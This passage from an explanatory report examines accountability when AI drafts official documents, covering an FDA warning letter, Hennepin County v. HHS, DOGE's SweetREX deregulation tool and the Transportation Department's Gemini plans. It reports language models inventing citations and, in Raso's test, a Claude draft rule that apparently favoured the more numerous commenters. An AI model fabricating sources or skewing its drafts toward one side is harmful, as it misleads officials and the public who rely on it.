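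A firm that knew so little might well have failed without AI too, perhaps by copying another company's procedures. But it would have been more likely to pay a consultant, who would probably have mentioned validation. With the AI agent, the firm could produce a full set of official-looking documents without talking to anyone who knew the law. FDA regulations require such consultants to have sufficient education, training and experience, and require the firm to record their names and qualifications. The FDA did not apply this rule to the AI agent, but it advised Purolea to hire a consultant who meets the standard before making drugs again.

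### Which person answers

The FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner and president, so it was clear who had to reply. In a large drug company, by contrast, a quality manager signs the procedures, a vice president sets the deadlines and the directors oversee both. The FDA threatened Purolea with seizure of its products and an injunction, both of which would mainly hurt the business, and did not mention prosecuting anyone. But US law lets prosecutors charge individuals in such cases, even those who did not know of the violation.

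They can do so under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, the president and general manager of a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabeled or below strength. The jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company, and in United States v. Dotterweich (1943) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that anyone with a "responsible share" in an illegal shipment could be guilty even without knowing of any wrongdoing. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least inform themselves about the risk, rather than on a public that could not protect itself. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

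United States v. Park (1975) extended the idea to the head of a large company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, Park argued that he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and he had failed to do so. Officials still have a defense if they can show they were powerless to act. Park was fined a total of $250, but penalties can include prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa egg company behind a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had no evidence that either knew the eggs were contaminated.

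Suppose a quality manager signs sixty AI-drafted procedures without reading them, one lacks a necessary cleaning step, and the company ships a drug made under it. Under federal law, a drug is adulterated if its maker's methods do not conform to good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, and shipping an adulterated drug across state lines is a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the manager's job included the power to prevent the violation, but not that the manager knew about the missing step or that a patient fell ill.

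The manager might argue that the company allowed a single afternoon for sixty documents and refused to allow more, and a jury might accept that the manager was powerless. But the same evidence would implicate the executive who set the deadline, whom the doctrine also covers. In this respect the doctrine works against the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, since it lets prosecutors follow responsibility upward from the nearest operator, though they still decide whom to charge.

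Strict liability is also fairer to a drug company's manager than it would be to a housing department's director. FDA regulations require people who supervise drug production to have the education, training and experience for the job, so they would usually notice a missing cleaning step when reading a procedure.

Such a manager would probably never be taken to court, because prosecutors rarely use the doctrine. The FDA's staff manual lists factors to consider, such as whether the violation could harm the public, was obvious or followed warnings the company had ignored. A manager can be convicted without knowing of the violation, but knowledge can count in the decision to prosecute. The doctrine covers only food, drugs and a few other fields, such as water pollution.

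Directors have a separate duty of oversight, which they owe to the company and not to the public. It comes from a 1996 decision by a court in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and its shareholders sued the directors. Chancellor William Allen, who approved a settlement, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention, and that they are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in Stone v. Ritter (2006) and made clear that shareholders must prove bad faith by showing that the directors set up no system at all or consciously ignored the one they had.

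Such suits nearly always failed until Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a case about Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court let the case proceed because the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety, the company's most important legal risk. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers also owe the duty, within their own areas.

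After these decisions, the directors of a drug company need a regular way of hearing about quality, but they do not have to read procedures. They would probably not be liable if they had never asked whether the quality staff read AI drafts before signing, but they would face liability if they learned from reports that nobody did and took no action.

The manager who signed the sixty procedures is harder to hold liable. Many quality managers are not corporate officers, so the 2023 ruling does not cover them. An officer's carelessness is not bad faith, although an officer who knows that the law requires a review and signs without doing one comes much closer to it. Any damages go to the company, not its patients. At a firm like Purolea, if the owner holds all the shares, no other shareholder can bring the suit.

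### Rules that no inspector reads

Very little of this applies to a staff handbook. Suppose a company with offices in five states asks a model to write its leave policy, and the head of human resources approves it after a quick look. The policy leaves out the paid sick leave that one of those states guarantees. Employees there will follow the policy as they would any other company rule.

No general law requires a particular person or department to read and approve a handbook, or the company to keep evidence that anyone did. Government inspectors do not routinely ask for such evidence. Without waiting for a complaint, the FDA could cite Purolea for failing to review its procedures, but a sick employee who loses pay has to complain to a labor agency or go to court. The employee must first find out that state law promises more than the handbook does, which the handbook does not mention. Even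 if the employee wins, the case will be about the unpaid leave, not whether anyone read the policy. The head of human resources answers only to an employer, which may not want to know how the policy was written.

The doctrine under which Park was convicted does not apply to an ordinary handbook. Directors would also face little risk of liability, unless leave pay became as large a legal risk as food safety is for an ice cream maker and they ignored it.

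A company could voluntarily adopt some of the drug industry's approach by naming one approver for each policy and having an internal auditor occasionally ask that person why a clause is there and what the policy leaves out. This need not take much work. Even for drug plants, BioPharm International suggests matching the review to the risk, with less scrutiny for an internal training outline than for a master production record. In a handbook, the sections on pay, leave, discipline and safety would need a careful reader, but the dress code usually would not. However, an auditor works for the company, so managers can ignore the auditor's questions more easily than the FDA's.

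## Hennepin County v. HHS: grant conditions that cited studies that do not exist

Unlike the employee with the faulty handbook, people bound by a US federal agency's rule can ask a judge to set it aside if the agency did not give good reasons for it. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them, gives them this right. In July 2026, two counties and two nonprofits used the APA to challenge new conditions that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had announced for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Some of the studies HHS cited in support of the conditions do not seem to exist.

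### A program that runs on evidence

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in the appropriations act for 2010 to pay only for teaching that is medically accurate, age-appropriate and effective in reducing teen pregnancy. In the 1990s and 2000s, Congress had paid mostly for abstinence education, without requiring that it work. Teen pregnancy rates then rose in 2006 and 2007 after years of decline, according to the plaintiffs' opening brief, Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026).

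It also divided the money into two tiers. After administrative costs, three-quarters goes to Tier 1, for replicating programs already "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest goes to Tier 2, for developing and testing new programs, which can move up to Tier 1 if they succeed. King County, Washington, one of the plaintiffs, had a Tier 2 grant to study Stepping Stones, which gives one-to-one health education to young men involved with the courts or the child welfare system. If the study had shown that Stepping Stones works, another county could have used Tier 1 money to copy it.

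Unlike a housing director, who can order lead tests because they seem prudent, HHS officials can put a teaching method into Tier 1 only if someone has already tested it. A study showing that the method works is therefore part of what makes spending under a Tier 1 notice legal.

Congress gave the program $101 million for 2026, although the administration had proposed ending it. In the next sentence of the same act, Congress gave a separate $35 million to education that teaches only abstinence.

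In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper recounts how HHS changed its grant conditions. In July 2025, HHS told grant recipients to follow a new policy that, among other things, ruled out material that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors. Another judge, Beryl Howell, threw the policy out that October as vague and unexplained, and HHS did not appeal. On June 23, 2026, HHS published two notices of funding opportunity, in which an agency invites grant applications and sets the conditions. The notices brought back much of the 2025 policy and added new requirements. Recipients had to include "sexual risk avoidance", which both sides took to mean abstinence-only teaching, and teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS ended nearly all the existing grants,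 which had two years left to run.

In *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), HHS's lawyers argued that the notices bound nobody, because a funding notice only describes how an agency will choose among applicants and anyone who objects to a condition can decline the money. Cooper disagreed. HHS still had to pick the winners, but an applicant whose program did not fit the conditions had already lost, so for the plaintiffs the notices worked as binding rules from the day HHS published them.

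### Seven articles

HHS claimed in the notices that girls who receive body literacy education are much more likely to remain abstinent than their "body-illiterate peers". If true, this would matter because Congress lets Tier 1 pay for programs proven to reduce teen pregnancy or the behavior that leads to it. HHS cited seven journal articles in this part of the notices, several of them to support that claim.

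Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked for the seven articles and described the results in a declaration filed on July 15. Talmor could not find five of them as HHS had cited them. Two seemed to be "completely made up". The other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. Talmor concluded that even if HHS had meant to cite the real articles, they did not support its claims.

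Talmor was working for one side, but anyone with access to a library can repeat the check, and HHS did not dispute the result. Nine days after the declaration, its lawyers wrote that HHS had "considered the available evidence". They pointed the judge to pages 5 to 12 of the notice to show that the agency had explained itself. Those include the pages that cite the missing articles, but the lawyers did not mention the articles in their argument on the merits.

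The plaintiffs, who had just lost their funding and had lawyers, found the flaw 22 days after HHS published the notices. Outsiders had no reason to look earlier because the APA exempts grants from its requirement that agencies ask for public comment on new rules.

### The four errors in State Farm

Under arbitrary and capricious review, US courts set aside agency action that is unreasoned or unsupported by evidence. The judge compares the reasons the agency gave when it acted with the evidence it had, and asks whether a reasonable agency could have justified the action that way on that evidence, not whether the policy is wise. The evidence is normally the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided.

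The standard account of the test comes from Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The federal traffic safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It dropped the requirement in 1981 after learning that nearly all new cars would have automatic belts that passengers could easily detach, which made the safety benefit doubtful. State Farm, an insurer, sued. The Supreme Court held that even if the agency was right about the belts, it had never explained why it did not require airbags instead.

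According to the Court, a decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or gave one so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

Cooper found that HHS had probably committed the first error by requiring every recipient to teach abstinence, because Congress had funded abstinence education separately. In a footnote, Cooper compared this to an agency that receives $100 million for college sports and another $35 million for college bobsledding, then spends the $100 million on bobsledding too. HHS's lawyers reasonably replied that Congress had neither required nor prohibited abstinence teaching in the larger program, leaving the agency to fill the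 gap. That reply would be stronger if HHS had made abstinence one option among several.

HHS made the second error in several requirements. It told recipients to let parents withdraw their children from particular lessons, but did not consider how this would affect programs that Tier 1 recipients are supposed to copy faithfully. It also discouraged material that treats teenage sex as normal, without considering how recipients could then teach pregnancy prevention. An official from King County told the court that a program cannot change sexual behavior without discussing it.

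The third error includes the made-up articles and better-documented problems. The plaintiffs' witnesses said that abstinence-only teaching generally does not delay sex or reduce pregnancy. HHS had also ended King County's grant partly because the county's lessons did not mention risks of birth control such as "later infertility", although a large body of evidence contradicts that risk. All this evidence came from the plaintiffs, because HHS offered none. Cooper acknowledged that conclusions reached this early, without the full administrative record, could change.

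Cooper did not formally find the fourth error. The closest remark in the opinion is that teaching teenagers to avoid pregnancy without discussing intercourse seems to defy "social reality, common sense, and scientific evidence alike".

### What the ruling rests on

The 61-page opinion mentions the missing articles in one sentence, followed by a quotation from Talmor's declaration. Cooper would very probably have ruled the same way if the issue had not come up.

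Two of the other grounds are unrelated to studies. Cooper found the notices too vague, because HHS told recipients to "align" with its priorities without defining terms such as "gender ideology" or the "normalization" of teenage sex. HHS had also changed its policy without acknowledging it. Under FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), an agency may change its policy without proving the new one better, but it must show that it knows it is changing and give good reasons. Without explanation, HHS had dropped the expert review that identified effective programs, cut Tier 1 projects from five years to two after saying that a shorter period would not be enough, and given extra points to applicants who had never held one of these grants.

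The body literacy condition would have been hard to defend even if all seven articles had been real, because Tier 1 recipients are supposed to replicate existing programs. HHS wrote in the Tier 1 notice that there was a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and the plaintiffs presented evidence that no existing program both centered on body literacy and met the other new conditions.

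The Hennepin County ruling does not decide the harder case of a well-reasoned rule that cites 40 studies, two of them invented. Under the APA, courts must consider whether an error was prejudicial, which usually means asking whether it could have affected the decision. An agency with 38 sound studies could argue that it would have adopted the same rule anyway, and it might well win. If it did, its officials would face no legal consequences for publishing invented evidence. An agency that had only the invented studies would probably lose, because without them it would have no explanation for its rule.

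The press gave the citations more weight than Cooper did. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reported the ruling under a headline about a judge finding that HHS had used fake sources. That headline is also wrong about the outcome, since the grants that HHS had ended stayed ended. Education Week's headline, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026), is closer to the actual grounds for the ruling.

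The APA's main advantage in this case was that it also covers what an agency leaves out. HHS cited nothing for some of the new lessons, such as one on how "artificially stimulated arousal" may affect boys' brains. The clause about water bills in Porto Alegre made no claim that a critic could disprove. But a US agency must give reasons for its rules, so a challenger can win by showing that it gave none, whether a person or an AI drafted the text.

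An agency must also have its reasons when it acts. At the hearing, a government lawyer said that not every program would have to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper called such qualifications sensible but would not count them, because they came from the lawyer and HHS had written "required" in the notices. The same principle should rule out a reason that an official gets from a chatbot after somebody sues. An agency that uses a model therefore has a practical incentive to find out why each clause is there before anyone signs.

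### Whether AI supplied the citations

Cooper called the bad references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", an inference from the kind of mistake. Cooper did not find that anyone at HHS had used a language model, and did not need that finding to decide the case. HHS is not known to have admitted or denied using AI for the notices.

The inference is reasonable. A careless person can put a real article in the wrong journal or garble its title, which might account for three of the references. It is hard to see how carelessness alone would produce the two references that match no real article. Language models make both kinds of mistake. But someone could have written the notices by hand and asked a chatbot only for supporting studies, as the project staff in Tromsø did for part of their report. The seven references therefore leave open whether a model drafted the grant conditions.

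The rest of the lawsuit may not settle it either. If the case continues, HHS will have to produce the administrative record, but agencies usually leave out drafts and internal discussion, and a chat log would probably count as one of these. Courts also presume that officials acted properly, so a challenger needs strong evidence before a judge will let anyone question officials about how they wrote a document. The question will come up more often if federal agencies carry out their plans to draft regulations with AI.

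HHS had already been warned publicly about citing nonexistent studies. In May 2025 a commission led by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, and the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The evidence of AI use was stronger than in the Hennepin County case, because The Washington Post found that some of the report's web links contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to references. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version. Nobody could challenge the report in court because it set out findings and bound no one, and the commission could fix it by changing the footnotes. A year later HHS cited nonexistent studies in a document that decided who could receive federal money, so a judge could demand reasons for the policy itself.

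It is not publicly known who at HHS approved the 2026 notices. According to the notices, a grants management officer issues each award in coordination with a senior political appointee, under an August 2025 executive order. The order also required agencies to put a senior appointee in charge of reviewing new funding announcements, so an appointee probably had some part in clearing these notices. The review is meant to ensure that grants fit the agency's priorities and the national interest, which a reviewer can confirm without checking any footnotes. Similarly, South Africa's communications minister gave feedback on a draft policy whose bibliography nobody had questioned.

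### Who paid for it

On August 19, 2026, Cooper's one-page *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until the case ends. HHS cannot use its notices in the meantime, but it may invite applications under the old guidelines and may later adopt a similar policy if it can give lawful reasons. Cooper wrote that HHS was "perfectly entitled" to its own views on teen pregnancy. No official is known to have faced discipline over the citations.

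The organizations that had lost their grants did not get them back. Common Dreams, a news site, valued the terminated grants at about $67 million. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, a plaintiff that works in Iowa and Nebraska, had announced ten layoffs, including an educator who had been there for almost thirty years. Hennepin County, Minnesota, did not know whether its program, which was on track to reach more than 5,000 participants, could continue. King County expected to run out of money within two months, which would largely waste three years of its study of Stepping Stones.

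Cooper accepted that these losses were serious but left the terminations in place because it was unclear which court had power over them. Under the Tucker Act, claims against the federal government over contracts worth more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims. Judges disagree on whether grants like these are contracts. If they are, Cooper had no power to restore them, and HHS might never recover money it paid out under a mistaken order.

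The fourth plaintiff, the Sexuality Information and Education Council of the United States, had no grant and so no contract, so Cooper thought its claim probably did belong in his court. But emergency relief requires irreparable harm, and he did not think its main loss, membership dues from organizations whose grants had ended, met that standard. The plaintiffs with the worst losses were the ones whose claims might not belong in his court.

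This leaves a gap in accountability even where the APA works well. The plaintiffs had a forum in Bovens's sense, but the court questioned HHS about its policy, not about who had put the articles into the notices or why nobody had looked them up. HHS had to defend the conditions, and anything it said about the citations would have made its position worse.

The ruling's influence on other agencies is uncertain. By September 3, government lawyers in a separate grant case were distinguishing it from theirs, under the heading "Hennepin County Illustrates What This Case Lacks" in *Defendants' Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

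In the Hennepin County case, the plaintiffs asked the court on September 2 to hold the program's funds, probably because money that Congress appropriates for a single year generally lapses if the agency has not committed it by September 30. HHS opposed the request on September 11, and the plaintiffs replied on September 16. That reply is the latest entry in Georgetown Law's list of the major filings, which shows no appeal, final judgment or decision on the funds.

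## US plans to draft federal regulations with AI

Some US officials have made plans to draft rules with a language model, although nobody has shown that HHS meant to use one for its grant notices. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. Its engineers built a tool to do this and tried it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). By the end of that year, the Department of Transportation was planning to draft its rules with Google's Gemini.

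For most federal regulations, the agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, collects comments from the public and then publishes a final rule. Each notice includes a preamble that gives the agency's reasons and, in a final rule, answers the public's comments. The preamble is usually much longer than the rule itself, and judges look there for those reasons when somebody challenges a rule as arbitrary and capricious. To delete a rule, an agency normally has to go through the same steps and explain why it has changed its mind.

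### DOGE's plan to delete half the rules

The Washington Post reported on the plan in July 2025 after obtaining a DOGE slide presentation dated July 1. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reprints much of the report. DOGE wanted to run about 200,000 regulations through its "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and expected that about half could be eliminated because statutes no longer required them. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, agencies had until September 1 to finish their lists of regulations to drop, which DOGE would then combine into a single "delete list". DOGE aimed to finish by January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's second inauguration.

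DOGE promised that AI would cut the staff hours needed to delete regulations by 93%. Mike Silver, a lawyer who spent more than 12 years at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains the calculation in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*. DOGE assumed that deleting one section of a regulation takes 36 hours, 30 from lawyers and six from policy analysts, and that AI would cut this to 2.4 hours. For 100,000 sections, the total would fall from 3.6 million hours to 240,000, or from about 1,800 years of full-time work to 120.

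Silver thought the 2.4 hours too optimistic but was more startled by the 36. Silver helped write a CFPB rule that bans companies from tying a loan officer's pay to a loan's interest rate. Seven lawyers and economists worked on it nearly full time for more than a year. A smaller team could revoke it, but the underlying statute, which is much stricter, would then apply automatically, so the bureau would have to work out what lenders should do next. That is harder than deleting the rule's text. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors deregulation, found that DOGE's estimate of $3.3 trillion a year in economic benefits also looked logically flawed.

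DOGE claimed in the presentation that the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks and written "100% of deregulations" at the CFPB. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds, perhaps more than a thousand, lines of regulations. One said the tool had misread the law in several places and so wrongly concluded that HUD's rules went beyond the statute.

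The Daily Beast reported that DOGE had deleted more than a thousand regulations, but a decision in the tool does not repeal a regulation until the agency publishes the repeal. DOGE expected a surge of repeals in the fall of 2025, which had not reached the White House when Ascher and Lewis checked for *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. DOGE was finished by December, according to *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) in The Regulatory Review. Its author, who once led the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, noted that the office had since set much shorter deadlines for reviewing repeals, so the pressure for speed has continued without DOGE.

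### How SweetREX works

Democracy Forward, a legal organization critical of the administration, obtained records about the tool from HUD under the Freedom of Information Act. Wired had reported in August 2025 on a tool called SweetREX, apparently named after its developer, DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. The title of the released guide for reviewers, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), combines that name with the one in the Post's report, so the two are probably the same tool. One set of slides is subtitled "AI solution for regulation extermination".

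SweetREX processes regulations one section at a time. The software fetches the statutes that the regulation cites as its legal authority and gives them to a language model, along with more than 8,000 words of instructions. The model produces a finding on whether a statute requires the section, a recommendation to keep, delete or partly delete it, and an explanation. These go into a spreadsheet with one row per section.

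The instructions contain nine criteria for finding fault with a section. DOGE took them from an executive order and from Loper Bright, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Some are legal questions, such as whether a regulation has a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Others are policy judgments, such as whether a regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits or whether it holds back innovation.

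Agency staff then mark in the spreadsheet whether they agree with each finding. The software uses their answers to write a marked-up copy of the regulation and two notices, one for an ordinary proposal and one for a direct final rule, a faster route meant for changes unlikely to draw objections. Lawyers edit the notices and send them to OIRA. When the comment period ends, the software groups the comments by argument, the lawyers choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and a draft of that rule arrives by email within minutes.

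DOGE stated on several slides that agency staff "make all the decisions", but the guide describes deletion as "the default case". An official who wants to keep a section that the tool would delete must write three or four sentences explaining why it is essential, while deleting a section that the tool would keep takes about one sentence. An official who accepts the tool's finding and its reasoning writes nothing, so the reasons in the notice would presumably be the model's.

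The default also relies on the findings that are hardest to check. When SweetREX finds that a statute requires a section, it cites the provision, which a lawyer can look up. When it finds no such statute, the lawyer would have to search the law for a requirement that the model missed, which might be in a statute that the regulation does not cite. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. By that test, SweetREX's findings are much safer to use when they support keeping a rule than when they support removing it.

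In one respect SweetREX is better than anything in Tromsø or South Africa. The spreadsheet has columns for the email address of each policy and legal reviewer and for whether each has finished. If HUD kept these columns filled in, it could show who had agreed to delete a particular section and what reasons they had in front of them. Outsiders may not get to see this, though. HUD withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI, partly on the ground that prompts and "deliberative AI input" are privileged, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. (Several groups have gone to court over such records.)

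It is unclear who uses SweetREX now. HUD is the only agency where staff have confirmed a trial, and only DOGE has said that the CFPB used it. The worked examples in HUD's guide come from farm regulations, including one on penalties for sugar processors, which suggests that DOGE had also run the tool on the Department of Agriculture's rules. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, but it may not be SweetREX. Congress requires agencies to publish an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI. HUD's does not list SweetREX, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, and the department did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it had used the tool.

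### How much reading the plan allowed

One of the slides that HUD released breaks down the lawyers' time for each section of a regulation.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research what statutes require | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the proposal | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyze and respond to 100,000 or more comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

Ascher and Lewis put the human review of each AI-generated proposal at 12 minutes, but HUD's slide allots the 12 minutes to the comments and gives a lawyer half an hour for the proposal. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling also interprets the Post's copy of the slides as allowing 30 minutes for each proposed rule and each final rule.

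Neither figure leaves time for much reading. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for an adult, a lawyer can read 2,880 words in 12 minutes and 7,200 in half an hour. The Transportation Department's 2024 rule on airline refunds fills more than 70 pages of the Federal Register, at roughly a thousand words a page, so reading it once would take nearly five hours. Even the instructions DOGE wrote for the model would take more than half an hour to read.

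The airline rule is an unfair comparison for many repeals, which can be a few pages long. DOGE's hours are also per section, so a notice repealing ten sections would get ten times as many. A lawyer could therefore read a short notice in the time allowed, but could not also look up the statute, read the relevant cases and consider the effects of removing the section.

Reading 100,000 comments in 12 minutes would allow about 0.007 seconds for each, which Ascher and Lewis round up to 0.01 seconds. DOGE instead expected lawyers to read the software's summary of the arguments, and in 12 minutes they could read at most 2,880 words of it. They would not know if the software had left an argument out of the summary.

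The estimate of hours without AI is just as unrealistic. Ten hours for 100,000 comments is about a third of a second each, and no agency works that fast. The CFPB needed what Silver calls an army of contractors to help process more than 1.4 million comments on its 2017 payday lending rule. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. The 93% saving is therefore measured against a process that never existed, and nobody has carried out the AI process either.

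### Gemini at the Transportation Department

The Transportation Department writes rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. In January 2026, ProPublica reported on its plans to draft regulations with AI, relying on department records and interviews with six staff members. The department did not comment.

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and leave the rest to staff. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. Three people said the presenter showed little concern about invented content, since staff would catch it.

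At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to go from an idea for a rule to a complete draft ready for OIRA. Zerzan said that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he told colleagues that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, saying "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

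Zerzan had a point that rules need not be perfect. Courts do not require it, and a department that polishes every rule for years leaves old and bad ones in force. His plan also leaves more time for checking than DOGE's did. If Gemini takes 20 minutes, staff have most of the 30 days to work on the draft. But if the department produces many drafts at once, the same people will have to work on all of them. Since Trump's return to office, the department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Ascher argues that the number of drafts an agency takes from a model should depend on how many its staff can properly review.

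The presenter also reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". A model could safely write the repetitive parts, but the preamble also has to give the agency's reasons. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that officials often discover problems with a policy while writing the case for it. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," she writes. An official who only proofreads a model's fluent explanation may miss problems that writing it would have revealed.

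ProPublica's sources may have described a sales pitch more than a working system. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" in a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no such plan elsewhere, and one called the department's claim "very much a marketing thing". However, a staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published.

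### A model's rule beside the real one

The best-known public test of a model's ability to draft regulations is almost two years old. *AI-Generated Regulation* (Raso, 2025), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the late-baggage part of the Transportation Department's airline refund rule. Connor Raso gave the model the department's 2021 proposal and the substantive comments on it, asked for a final rule, and compared the result with the one the department had published.

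Claude's draft had the right format but read more like a summary of a rule. It answered some comments in a sentence and ignored others. It also gave the airlines more of what they wanted. The real rule made airlines refund the bag fee if a bag arrived more than 12 hours after a domestic flight, while Claude's draft allowed 18. The real rule measured that time from when the passenger could leave the plane until the passenger got the bag. Claude's draft measured it from when the passenger filed a report, and the period could end when the airline gave notice that the bag was ready at the airport.

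Raso suspected that Claude was favoring the side with more comments, regardless of how persuasive they were. About 29 people and groups had commented, including 14 from the airline side and only four consumer groups. When Raso supplied four comments, two from each side, the draft moved much closer to the real rule, with a 12-hour limit for domestic flights. An agency is supposed to consider how persuasive comments are. If a model favors the more numerous side, a company could influence a rule by submitting the same argument many times.

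The test does not quite prove this. Removing most of the comments also removed any arguments and evidence in them, which may be why the draft changed. Models also give different answers on different attempts. The department's rule is not the only correct answer, since another administration might have chosen 18 hours and given good reasons for it. Raso's stronger objection was that Claude's draft did not give adequate reasons.

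Raso found Claude much better at summarizing comments than at the other tasks and expected later models to improve at those, which they have. A current model would very likely write a full-length preamble, so the complaint about brevity is probably out of date. No one appears to have published a comparable test of a 2026 model, but an agency could run one on its own past rules at little expense to see whether the bias toward numbers remains.

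### What AI can reasonably do in rulemaking

Supporters of these tools have a good case for using AI to search old regulations. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) argues that the federal code is too large for any administration to find all the rules that are duplicated or have drifted from their statutes, and that AI could show staff where to look. This case does not depend on wanting fewer regulations, since a model could also look for rules that are out of date because they are too weak. Although the foundation favors deregulation, it warned that a court might throw out a final rule over a detail invented by AI.

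Sorting comments is the other strong case for using AI. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. Silver would have a model do the first round of sorting and summarizing so that staff could focus on answering the comments. The Environmental Protection Agency plans to use AI to sort comments and has said that people will still supervise. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already analyzes comments with generative AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

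Supervisors cannot easily see what an AI summary of public comments leaves out, but an agency can measure how often summaries omit something. Ascher suggests having a model summarize the comments on a past rule and comparing the result with the agency's own analysis, or checking a new summary against a sample of comments that staff have independently identified as important. An agency that ran these tests could show a judge the results.

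Sorting can also go badly when officials ask the wrong question. In 2025 DOGE staff used ChatGPT to sort grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds work in history, literature and similar fields. They asked it whether each grant fell under the diversity, equity and inclusion programs that officials wanted to eliminate, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words. This became public through a lawsuit over the canceled grants.

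A one-line answer may be enough for a first sort if somebody then reads the application, but it is useless as a reason for ending a grant, because neither the scholar who lost the money nor a judge could tell what it was based on. The prompt also asked only about what officials were looking for, not about the quality of the project. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Government Executive that officials could just as easily have a model discard every comment on a proposed rule that mentions race or gender. No agency is known to have done so.

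Even DOGE's former general counsel, James Burnham, wrote that agencies would still need "human lawyers and human policy experts to do substantial work" after using every AI tool available. He was also one of four lawyers listed in the July 2025 slides as having "vetted and endorsed" the deregulation tool. Substantial work is hard to fit into the slide's 1.2 hours per section, so either DOGE's lawyers did not take its figures literally or they meant something modest by "substantial".

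### What is known by December 2026

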